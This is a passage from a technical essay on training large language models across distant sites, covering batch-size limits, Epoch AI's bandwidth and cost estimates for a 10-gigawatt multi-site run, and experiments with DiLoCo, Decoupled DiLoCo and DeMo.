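ΔL = ΔL<sub>max</sub> / (1 + b<sub>crit</sub>/b)

where b<sub>crit</sub> is the critical batch size. The formula implies the following trade between steps and text.

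| Batch size | Steps, compared with the fewest possible | Text, compared with the least possible |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Raising the batch size far beyond the critical batch size is a very inefficient way to save bandwidth. Going from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of exchanges by 45% but requires 5.5 times as much text, and therefore 5.5 times as much computation.

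The critical batch size therefore more or less fixes the number of updates, and the deadline fixes the time between them:

time between updates = training time × batch size ÷ total tokens

The formula doesn't include the number of chips or sites. Developers can't extend the deadline much, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the money.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows during training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain this intuitively: the closer a model comes to predicting real text, the more text it takes to detect what is still wrong. Larger runs can also use larger batches, almost entirely because they use more text, not because the model is bigger. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the number of steps needed at a given batch size barely changes with model size but does change with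 the amount of text. *Power Lines* (2025) fits a power law in which the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Doubling the text then allows batches about 40% larger but also requires about 40% more updates, so a bigger run with the same deadline has less time between exchanges.

### A large model over home broadband

Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits, or 7.5 megabytes, per second. The run processes 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which requires 235,000 updates. At 4 bytes per number, the gradient takes up 2.7 terabytes. The all-reduce for each update sends nearly twice that, 5.4 terabytes, which takes 8.3 days at that speed. All 235,000 updates would therefore take about 5,300 years, which is slightly more than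 Epoch AI's total because Epoch AI used rounder figures.

The constraint is bandwidth, and latency makes almost no difference. A ring of 10,000 homes would need about 20,000 rounds per exchange, which at 100 milliseconds each would add 33 minutes to an exchange that already takes more than a week. To finish the run in 100 days, a volunteer network would have to cut its traffic about 20,000-fold, even if the exchanges took up all of that time. Such networks therefore use methods that avoid synchronising at every step.

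The example favours home computers by assuming that each holds a complete replica of the model, whose weights alone take up 1.3 terabytes. Epoch AI also calculated the largest model that a 60-megabit-per-second link could synchronise in ten minutes, which was about 600 million parameters.

### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

Epoch AI's plan for a single run in the eastern United States applies the same formula to links 100 million times faster. It puts data centres next to 23 gas power plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, for a total of just over 10 gigawatts. It joins the sites in a ring of 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre.

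Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. The planned run is about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10 GW ÷ 196 kW per rack of 72 chips, including cooling | 51,000 racks, 3.7 million chips |
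| Computation in 100 days | 51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second × 30% of peak speed × 8.64 million seconds | 4.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time between updates | 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million | 4.75 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion × 2 bytes | 144 terabytes |
| Time to send it | 144 terabytes ÷ 750 terabytes per second | 0.19 seconds |
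| Latency around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 0.024 seconds |
| Slowdown with no overlap | 0.216 ÷ 4.75 | 4.5% |

The sites send data both ways around the ring at the same time, so each link carries the gradient only once in each direction. The 4.5% slowdown is within Epoch AI's target of 5%, which would add five days to a 100-day run.

Distance has little effect. A ring of 40,000 kilometres, long enough to circle the Earth, would have a latency of 0.2 seconds and raise the slowdown to about 8%. The model's design matters more. Replicas must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, although each token uses only 4 trillion. A conventional model with 4 trillion parameters would need one-eighteenth of the bandwidth for the same computation.

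The batch size is the least well-supported number. Epoch AI got 1.1 billion tokens by extending the power law in *Power Lines* to 2,000 trillion tokens, far beyond any published experiment. *Power Lines* also quotes an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million parameters, that puts the batch size at 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> for D tokens of text. With that formula, batches would be about 360 million tokens, the time between updates would fall to about 1.5 seconds, and the slowdown would rise to 14%. Tripling the bandwidth would bring the slowdown back below 6%.

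Epoch AI's network would cost about $410 million, less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres it connects. The racks would cost another $150 billion. One pair of fibres carries 6.4 terabytes per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Digging the trench costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the fibre and casing add $6,700 per kilometre, which brings the cost of the links to roughly $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites add $120 million. Tripling the bandwidth would raise the total to about $700 million at these prices, because the trench is the largest expense and the company digs it only once.

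The estimate seems to leave out the optical modules that put each channel onto the fibre, which a switch at the price Epoch AI uses doesn't normally include. With 7,500 channels per link and a module at each end, the ring would need 345,000 of them. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times as much as everything else in the network. The network would then account for more than 2% of construction costs, or under 1% if the racks are counted too, so a company that could afford the data centres could still easily afford to connect them.

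### Limits inside the cluster

Epoch AI's plan assumes that each site can coordinate its own chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could grow before that coordination became the problem, even with all the chips in one place. They simulated a simplified model rather than experimenting with millions of chips. A program searched for the best way to divide the model, combining data, pipeline and tensor parallelism with a method that places different experts on different chips.

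The difficulty comes from dividing the work into ever smaller pieces. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. A model with twice as many parameters then needs twice as much text and four times as much computation, so training it in the same time takes four times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each update takes only twice as much computation, so each chip does half as much work per update.

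Small pieces are inefficient because arithmetic shrinks faster than data as matrices get smaller. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d<sup>3</sup> operations and moves about 3d<sup>2</sup> numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 needs matrices with about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy, and with smaller ones it spends time waiting for data from its own memory. Traffic between chips also grows relative to arithmetic as the pieces shrink.

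Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run on H100s starts to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. They defined this as the point where chips drop below 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain. A developer can go further by paying for more chips and using each one less efficiently.

Latency sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates. A model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, forwards and backwards, has 480 operations that must happen one after another. If each takes at least 9 microseconds to start and pass on its result, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion such updates fit in three months, which at 4 million tokens each is 7,200 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 360 trillion parameters. Training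 takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, or 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> with Epoch AI's rounding. Adding chips doesn't help, since each operation still has to wait for the one before. This limit has little to do with geography, because light travels less than 2 kilometres through fibre in 9 microseconds, so the chips are already close together.

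Both numbers date from 2024 and depend heavily on their assumptions. Better hardware could raise the first, but only if several things improved together:

| Hardware | Efficient up to, for a conventional model |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Every chip linked at the speed used inside a server | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
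| Both changes | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |

Hardware has moved part of the way. The study's H100s had fast links within groups of eight chips, and the racks in the 10-gigawatt plan link 72. But chips have become faster at arithmetic, which lowers the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the H100 reached its limit earlier than the older A100 because its links and memory had improved less than its arithmetic.

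Batch sizes have probably changed the estimate more. The study started from batches of about 4 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were 16 times that. In the simplified calculation, the efficient limit rises with the square of the batch size, so this change alone would raise it about 250-fold. The study also assumed that batches grow fairly slowly as runs get bigger. When Epoch AI substituted the faster, roughly square-root growth from the earlier fit quoted in *Power Lines*, efficiency began to fall at 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. Since *Power Lines* found similar growth in its own experiments, a limit of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP now looks too low.

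That largely explains how Epoch AI could publish a lower limit and, a year later, plan a run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The plan's batches are 275 times larger than the original study's starting point, and its model is a mixture of experts, for which the study had already put the H100's limit at 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The plan's use of 500 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 works the other way, because it means more updates and a smaller model to divide among the chips. Latency is no obstacle, because an update in the plan lasts 4.75 seconds, about a thousand times the minimum. Even if efficiency started to fall a little early, the run would be more expensive but still possible.

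### The size of the largest run today

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known training run. The 10-gigawatt run would be 100 times larger. At the long-term growth rate of five times a year, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported in November 2026, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

Companies rarely publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Claude Mythos. But Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate such numbers. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says he put most of the Claude models released that year below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.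 In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models could be exceptions, and guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

Known training runs aren't large enough to need more than one site. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on one run for 100 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, it could perform about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 15 times as much as Grok 4 took. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s for the same period, or 40,000 if it used 16-bit arithmetic. A company might still split a run between sites if no single site had enough power.

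Smaller runs are also easier to spread across sites. If DeepSeek-V3's training were divided between two sites and lasted 100 days, the sites would have 37 seconds between updates. A single pair of fibres could carry the gradient, at 2 bytes per number, in 0.2 seconds. At that scale, ordinary data parallelism over dedicated fibre adds almost no delay.

The news report also describes a prediction by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He bases this on how quickly algorithms have improved, although companies still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the 10-gigawatt plan tests an extreme scale more than it shows what a leading model will need.

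### Failures, engineering and choice

Neither Epoch AI's plan nor the simulation accounts for hardware failures in its speed estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed chips that never fail, and thought that failures in clusters of a million chips would be difficult but probably manageable. If chips failed as often as they did in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 3.7 million would have an unexpected interruption about every 50 seconds, or once every ten updates. Its developers would have to keep the rest of the run going while they replaced faulty parts. This is also true in a single building, but long-distance links add more parts that can fail and make scheduling and saving backup copies more complicated.

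The formula also leaves out permits. Epoch AI's ring would cross many states, each with its own rules, and every site would need skilled workers and materials. Companies have another reason to prefer one campus, which is that a single cluster can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as some that don't. If a new method needed more communication, the owner of a scattered network could be at a disadvantage.

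The main reason to spread training across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centres that agree to cut their use for 22 hours a year, but this capacity is scattered. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, and the largest American power lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also worry about building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. However, the developer Crusoe designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can, and to link several sites, of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each, once they need more than 10 gigawatts in total.

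Companies have little reason to use hundreds of very small sites, "except perhaps for concealing them", as Epoch AI puts it in a note. Ordinary data parallelism makes this concealment hard at the largest scale, because every site must exchange the whole gradient however few chips it has. In the 10-gigawatt plan, each site needs two links of 750 terabytes per second, and a rack can send only 3.6 terabytes per second. A site would need more than 400 racks, drawing about 80 megawatts, to have enough network ports for both links. Epoch AI suggests that other equipment on the site could add the gradients together, which would halve the requirement to about 40 megawatts. A smaller model would need less bandwidth, so its sites could be smaller too.

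## What experiments show about synchronising less often

Replicas that exchange updates once every 500 steps send 500 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism, but their weights diverge between exchanges, which might make the combined model worse. The experiments therefore have to measure both the bandwidth a method saves and the extra computation needed to make up for any loss of quality.

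### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method of training a model on one sample of data after another. In local SGD, several machines each run SGD separately and average their weights only occasionally. Versions of this date to at least 1993, and Brendan McMahan and colleagues revived it in 2017 to train models on data that stays on people's phones.

*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that local SGD learns as much from each gradient as ordinary SGD on convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. For a run of 235,000 steps, like DeepSeek-V3's, that would be about 485 times fewer exchanges. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover language models. A 2021 study of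 image classifiers found that quality fell with 16 or more replicas.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, got better results with language models by changing how the replicas combine their work. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Each round has five steps:

1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H steps alone on its own share of the data and arrives at new weights, θ<sub>m</sub>. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). H is the synchronisation interval.
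3. Each replica calculates how far its weights have moved: Δ<sub>m</sub> = θ − θ<sub>m</sub>.
4. The replicas average these differences in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / M.
5. A second, outer optimiser applies the average to θ, and every replica restarts from the result.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one:

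v<sub>new</sub> = θ − ηΔ

θ<sub>new</sub> = v<sub>new</sub> + β(v<sub>new</sub> − v<sub>old</sub>)

Here v<sub>old</sub> is the value of v from the previous round, or the starting weights in the first round. The outer learning rate η is 0.7 and the momentum β is 0.9. Setting η to 1 and β to 0 would give the plain average of the replicas, as in local SGD.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four replicas move it to 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75. The average movement is 0.15, so plain averaging would give 0.85. DiLoCo first calculates v as 1 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.895, then adds momentum to reach 0.895 + 0.9 × (0.895 − 1) = 0.80, which is further than the average in the direction the replicas agreed on. Momentum speeds up the weight's movement if later rounds point the same way and slows it if they point the other way.

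For the four machines in the earlier example, raising H from 1 to 500 would cut the share of time they spend waiting for home broadband from 98% to 8%.

### The first results

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters on web text. For the main comparison, they took a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained for 24,000 steps and trained it for 64,000 more. They then measured its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

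| Method | Computation | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1 | 1 | None | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with 8 times the batch | 8 | 1 | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 replicas | 8 | 1 | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica with 8 times as many steps | 8 | 8 | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with the same computation and far less communication. However, the last row shows that running the steps one after another would have achieved more with the same computation, but taken eight times as long.

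The method tolerated long intervals quite well. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. When each replica had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%, even though the replicas were training on different kinds of text. Going from 8 to 64 replicas used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

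### Sending the model in pieces

Plain DiLoCo synchronises rarely, but each time it sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, data parallelism needs a link of 687 gigabits per second (Gbps). DiLoCo synchronising every 100 steps needs 72 Gbps, which is still far more than the 10 Gbps of a fast business internet connection. Synchronising a hundredth as often reduces the required bandwidth only about tenfold because each exchange still has to finish quickly.

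In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and exchanging them at different times. If there were two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, one would go at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The replicas kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged it when it arrived. The researchers also compressed each number they sent to four bits.

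In the largest of these tests by amount of text, two replicas trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism sent 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo sent 11. Of that 400-fold reduction, a factor of 100 came from the longer interval and a factor of 4 from compression. Over a 1 Gbps link, data parallelism would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo less than 9. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, the required bandwidth was 1 to 5 Gbps and grew little with model size. A larger model has more data to send, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it.

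The parts of this method seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) used only the overlap of communication and training, without dividing its 1.5-billion-parameter model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the original paper's interval and outer learning rate. These tests overlapped communication with five training steps, the most the original paper recommends, while that paper's main experiments used one. Developers therefore can't assume that savings from different papers will work together.

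### Larger models and more replicas

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how the drop in quality depends on scale. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, exchanged updates every 30 steps, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. For a given model size, every method trained on the same amount of text. They then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of data parallelism.

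| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly with scale. In Charles and colleagues' fit for data parallelism, loss is inversely proportional to model size to the power 0.095. Computation rises with the square of model size, since they used 20 tokens per parameter. Offsetting a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more computation. By this measure, offsetting the higher loss from using eight replicas takes about 42% more computation at 550 million parameters and about 25% more at 2.4 billion. With four replicas at 10 billion parameters, it takes only about 6% more.

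Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The trend is very clear up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas the gap between the two methods then stays at about 0.3% up to 10 billion. The settings for the two largest models were predicted rather than tuned, which might explain why the improvement stopped. The results don't show that the gap would disappear at the frontier.

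Data parallelism may also be too weak a baseline. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, did better than data parallelism at every model size, apparently because the outer momentum helps training. A company with one large site could use the same method. Compared with a single replica, eight replicas needed about 35% more computation at 2.4 billion parameters, rather than the 25% found when comparing with data parallelism. Four replicas at 10 billion parameters needed about 10% more, rather than 6%.

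### Why extra replicas cost quality

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, found that replicas training alone move in directions almost at right angles to each other. If M movements of equal length are at right angles, their average is 1/√M as long as each one, so with 16 replicas it is a quarter of the length. Averaging keeps what the replicas have in common and cancels most of the rest, which probably includes some useful learning as well as noise.

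The paper's remedy is to average the directions and lengths of the replicas' movements separately, so that the combined movement is as long as a typical replica's. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests. Even with this method applied to most of the model, quality was slightly lower with 16 replicas than with 8.

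Adding replicas also runs into the limit on useful batch size. Each outer update combines the text that all the replicas have processed since the last one. The original DiLoCo paper suggests that this is effectively too large a batch, so additional text adds little, as it does beyond the critical batch size in ordinary training. Giving each replica less text per step doesn't solve the problem, because its own steps then become too noisy.

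The reason larger models lose less is less certain. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that averaging causes less interference between what the replicas have learned in models with more parameters. Larger models also usually train on more text, which may help by itself. In the Google paper, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas scored 54.4% on text tests after 26 billion tokens, against 55.1% with data parallelism. After 1.3 trillion tokens it was slightly ahead, at 64.9% against 64.5%. The model's size was the same in both cases, so size can't be the whole explanation.

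### Decoupled DiLoCo

Earlier versions make every replica keep pace with the slowest one, but Decoupled DiLoCo does not. Each replica, which the paper calls a learner, trains continuously and exchanges one of 24 fragments at each step with a central program, the syncer. The syncer needs a fragment from only one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It combines the fragments it receives, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. If a learner fails, the others continue training, and the failed learner copies the current weights from a working one when it returns.

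Some of the best-known results come from simulations. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, gives these figures:

| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed with eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |
| Share of time spent on useful work despite failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
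| Average score on benchmarks | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |
| Speed across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps | 1 | More than 20 | Real training |

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters that takes one second per step, with chips busy 95% of the time. The lower figure includes compression to four bits per number. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps, so synchronising differently reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 60, and compression reduces it by a further factor of 4.

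The failure figures assume 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The 27% is for a system that stops completely whenever a chip fails. A fairer comparison is the "elastic" data parallelism Google already uses, which continues on fewer chips and reached 58% in the same simulation. The assumed failure rate is also high. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a chip would fail about once every six years. The 10-gigawatt plan's 3.7 million chips would then cause about as many interruptions as 600,000 chips did in the simulation. With 600,000 chips, elastic data parallelism did useful work 69% of the time, and eight decoupled learners did so 94% of the time.

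That difference could matter more to a large company than the saving in bandwidth. Going from 69% to 94% gives 36% more useful computation from the same chips. This gain is about the same size as the penalty for using eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, and the penalty would be smaller if larger models really do lose less. A company might therefore choose this kind of training for its reliability, even inside one building.

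In the real test across the United States, Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters with eight learners in four regions. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight learners in one data centre. Data parallelism was more than 20 times slower over the same links, but Google had made no effort to reserve extra bandwidth for it, and the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The test shows that ordinary links between data centres can carry the traffic. It did not measure the quality of the trained model, and the evidence on quality comes from other models.

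A 9-billion-parameter model trained with less frequent synchronisation scored 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% for data parallelism, and 55.3% on image tests, against 56.2%. The largest comparison by computation used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also mentions a contrary result from Acker and colleagues (2025), whose version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism.

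Decoupled DiLoCo also reduces the need for identical hardware. Google combined two generations of its own chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and added random differences in speed. When training waited for every learner, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The decoupled version raised this to 100% with similar quality. In another test, Google quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run, to simulate borrowing spare chips at night, and finished in 62% of the usual time. All of this hardware belonged to one company, which could control the software and trust every learner.

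### Three supercomputers on two continents

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from academic researchers with less computing power. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps. After 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place with the same amount of text, number of steps and total batch size.

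Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this difference corresponds to a loss about 6% higher. Charles and colleagues found a gap of less than 1% for a model of similar size with up to four replicas. By their scaling law, closing a 6% gap would take about 3.5 times as much computation.

Palanciyan and colleagues attribute the result to matching the number of steps and the batch size. They note that the replicas in Photon, an earlier system reported to outperform centralised training, took about eight times as many steps as the baseline. This explains why their result differs from Photon's, but not why it differs from that of Charles and colleagues, who also gave every method the same amount of text and divided each batch among the replicas.

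Poor tuning is a more likely explanation. Raising the centralised run's learning rate improved its perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, so the original settings were far from ideal even without DiLoCo. The distributed runs used the outer learning rate and momentum from the 2023 paper, but Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and the interval between exchanges. Training was also short, since the reported speeds and times imply about 3.9 billion tokens, or 6.5 per parameter, roughly a third of what Charles and colleagues used. Google's results suggest that DiLoCo does worse with less training text.

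Sites leaving and rejoining probably weren't the main cause. LUMI and Frontier dropped out of the three-site run, and Snellius continued alone. But an earlier run on just LUMI and Snellius did even worse, with a perplexity of 37.5.

The two-site run also took 19 hours and 48 minutes, while the centralised run on Snellius alone took 5 hours and 41 minutes. When two groups of chips at LUMI exchanged weights every 100 steps, the exchange and saving backup copies took about 110 seconds per round, or 32% of the time. At an interval of 1,000 steps, this share fell to 5.7%. Differences between the machines caused further delays. When each site had the same amount of work, the fastest was idle for 75% of each round. Giving it more work cut this to 8%.

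The experiment covered a single small model, and Palanciyan and colleagues present their work as a way for researchers to combine scattered allowances of computing time, not as a competitor to centralised training. Still, the result suggests that Google's near-equal results depend on careful tuning. Tuning takes many trial runs, so a group with little computing power may have to accept a much larger loss of quality.

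### From eight replicas to ten thousand

A volunteer network might need thousands of replicas, far more than any of these experiments used. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the cost by extending the results of Charles and colleagues. It calculated that going from one replica to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in computation. Eight is three doublings, so each doubling multiplies the computation needed by the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145. Ten thousand replicas are 13.3 doublings, which gives

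1.145<sup>13.3</sup> ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 replicas would therefore need about six times as much computation as a centralised run of the same quality.

The answer changes noticeably with the starting figure. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their results. In it, loss is proportional to N<sup>−0.0985</sup> × M<sup>0.0116</sup>, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. To keep the loss constant as M grows, N has to grow as M<sup>0.118</sup> (0.0116/0.0985 = 0.118). Computation grows as N<sup>2</sup>, so it grows as M<sup>0.236</sup>.

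| Replicas | Epoch AI's estimate | From the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 3.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 10,000 | 6.0 times | 8.8 times |

Only the first row lies within the range that Charles and colleagues tested. Ten thousand replicas are 1,250 times as many as they used, and more than 150 times the 64 in the 2023 paper, where the last few doublings already added almost nothing. The extrapolation could easily be too optimistic. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each would have only 6,300 tokens per step, about three passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. The fitted formula for batch size lets the total grow with the number of replicas, but only about 23-fold in this case, so each replica's share would still be very small. On the other hand, the estimate applies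 one average penalty to every model size, although larger models tend to lose less.

The penalty depends on the number of replicas, not the number of chips, and well-connected machines can share one replica. This favours organisations with a few large sites over networks of isolated home computers.

For a company that can afford dedicated fibre, even a small increase in computation may be more expensive than the bandwidth saved. Epoch AI's rule gives an 84% increase for the 23 sites of the 10-gigawatt plan, though the increase might be much smaller for a very large model. Even a 10% increase would require about $24 billion of additional data centres and chips, or ten more days of training, while the fibre network costs about $2 billion, including the optical modules. Such a company would have little reason to synchronise less often just to save bandwidth, unless it couldn't get permission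 for the fibre or didn't want anyone to notice it being laid.

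## What experiments show about sending less data and splitting the model

Synchronising less often reduces the number of exchanges, but each message can still be as large as the model. Researchers have also tried to shrink the messages, and to divide a model among machines that each have too little memory to hold all of it. Sending less data between replicas does not reduce the traffic between the parts of a divided model, which needs its own compression.

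### Three ways to shrink an update

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 2 shrinks the message to an eighth of its size, but the sender has to round heavily, because a 2-bit number can take only four values instead of 65,536. Streaming DiLoCo uses quantisation with four-bit values.

Sparsification sends only some of the values in an update, usually the largest, and the receiver treats the rest as zero. The message must also include each value's position. Suppose a machine divides its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 128 largest from each, about 3%. If each value takes 2 bits and each position takes 12, a block needs 1,792 bits, compared with 65,536 if all its values were sent at 16 bits each. The message is about 37 times smaller, and most of it is positions.

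Used alone, this would throw away 97% of every update. Error feedback saves the omitted part and adds it to the next one. If Δ is the new update and e is what the machine saved from earlier rounds, then in each round

total = βe + Δ

sent = Q(top-k(total))

e<sub>new</sub> = total − sent

Here top-k picks the k values largest in magnitude, and Q quantises them. The machine subtracts the quantised values it sent, so the leftovers it saves include the rounding errors. Setting β slightly below 1 makes old leftovers fade.

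Suppose a model has three weights, training moves them by 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 in every round, and the machine can send only one value per round. With β = 1 and no rounding:

| Round | Total | Sent | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.4 for the first weight | 0, 0.3, −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6, −0.4 | 0.6 for the second | 0.4, 0, −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.6 | 0.8 for the first | 0, 0.3, −0.6 |
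| 4 | 0.4, 0.6, −0.8 | −0.8 for the third | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |

After four rounds, every weight has moved in the right direction. Without error feedback, the machine would have sent 0.4 for the first weight every round, and the other two would never have moved. The drawback is delay, since the third weight did not move until round 4.

### DeMo and SparseLoCo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) provides error feedback without using extra memory. Many optimisers already store momentum, a running total of recent gradients. In DeMo, each machine keeps its own momentum, sends the largest parts of it at every step, and subtracts what it sent. Before choosing what to send, the machine rewrites each block of its momentum as a sum of waves, as JPEG compression does with images, so that a few numbers can describe a broad pattern.

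"DeMo: Decoupled Momentum Optimization" reports training two models on 100 billion tokens each. In the 320-million-parameter model, DeMo cut the data each chip sent per step from 637 megabytes to 7.5, a factor of 85. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it cut the data from 2,417 megabytes to 55, a factor of 44. Both models scored slightly higher on three benchmarks than models trained with ordinary data parallelism. But the ordinary runs used recommended learning rates, because searching for the best ones for such long runs would have taken too much compute.

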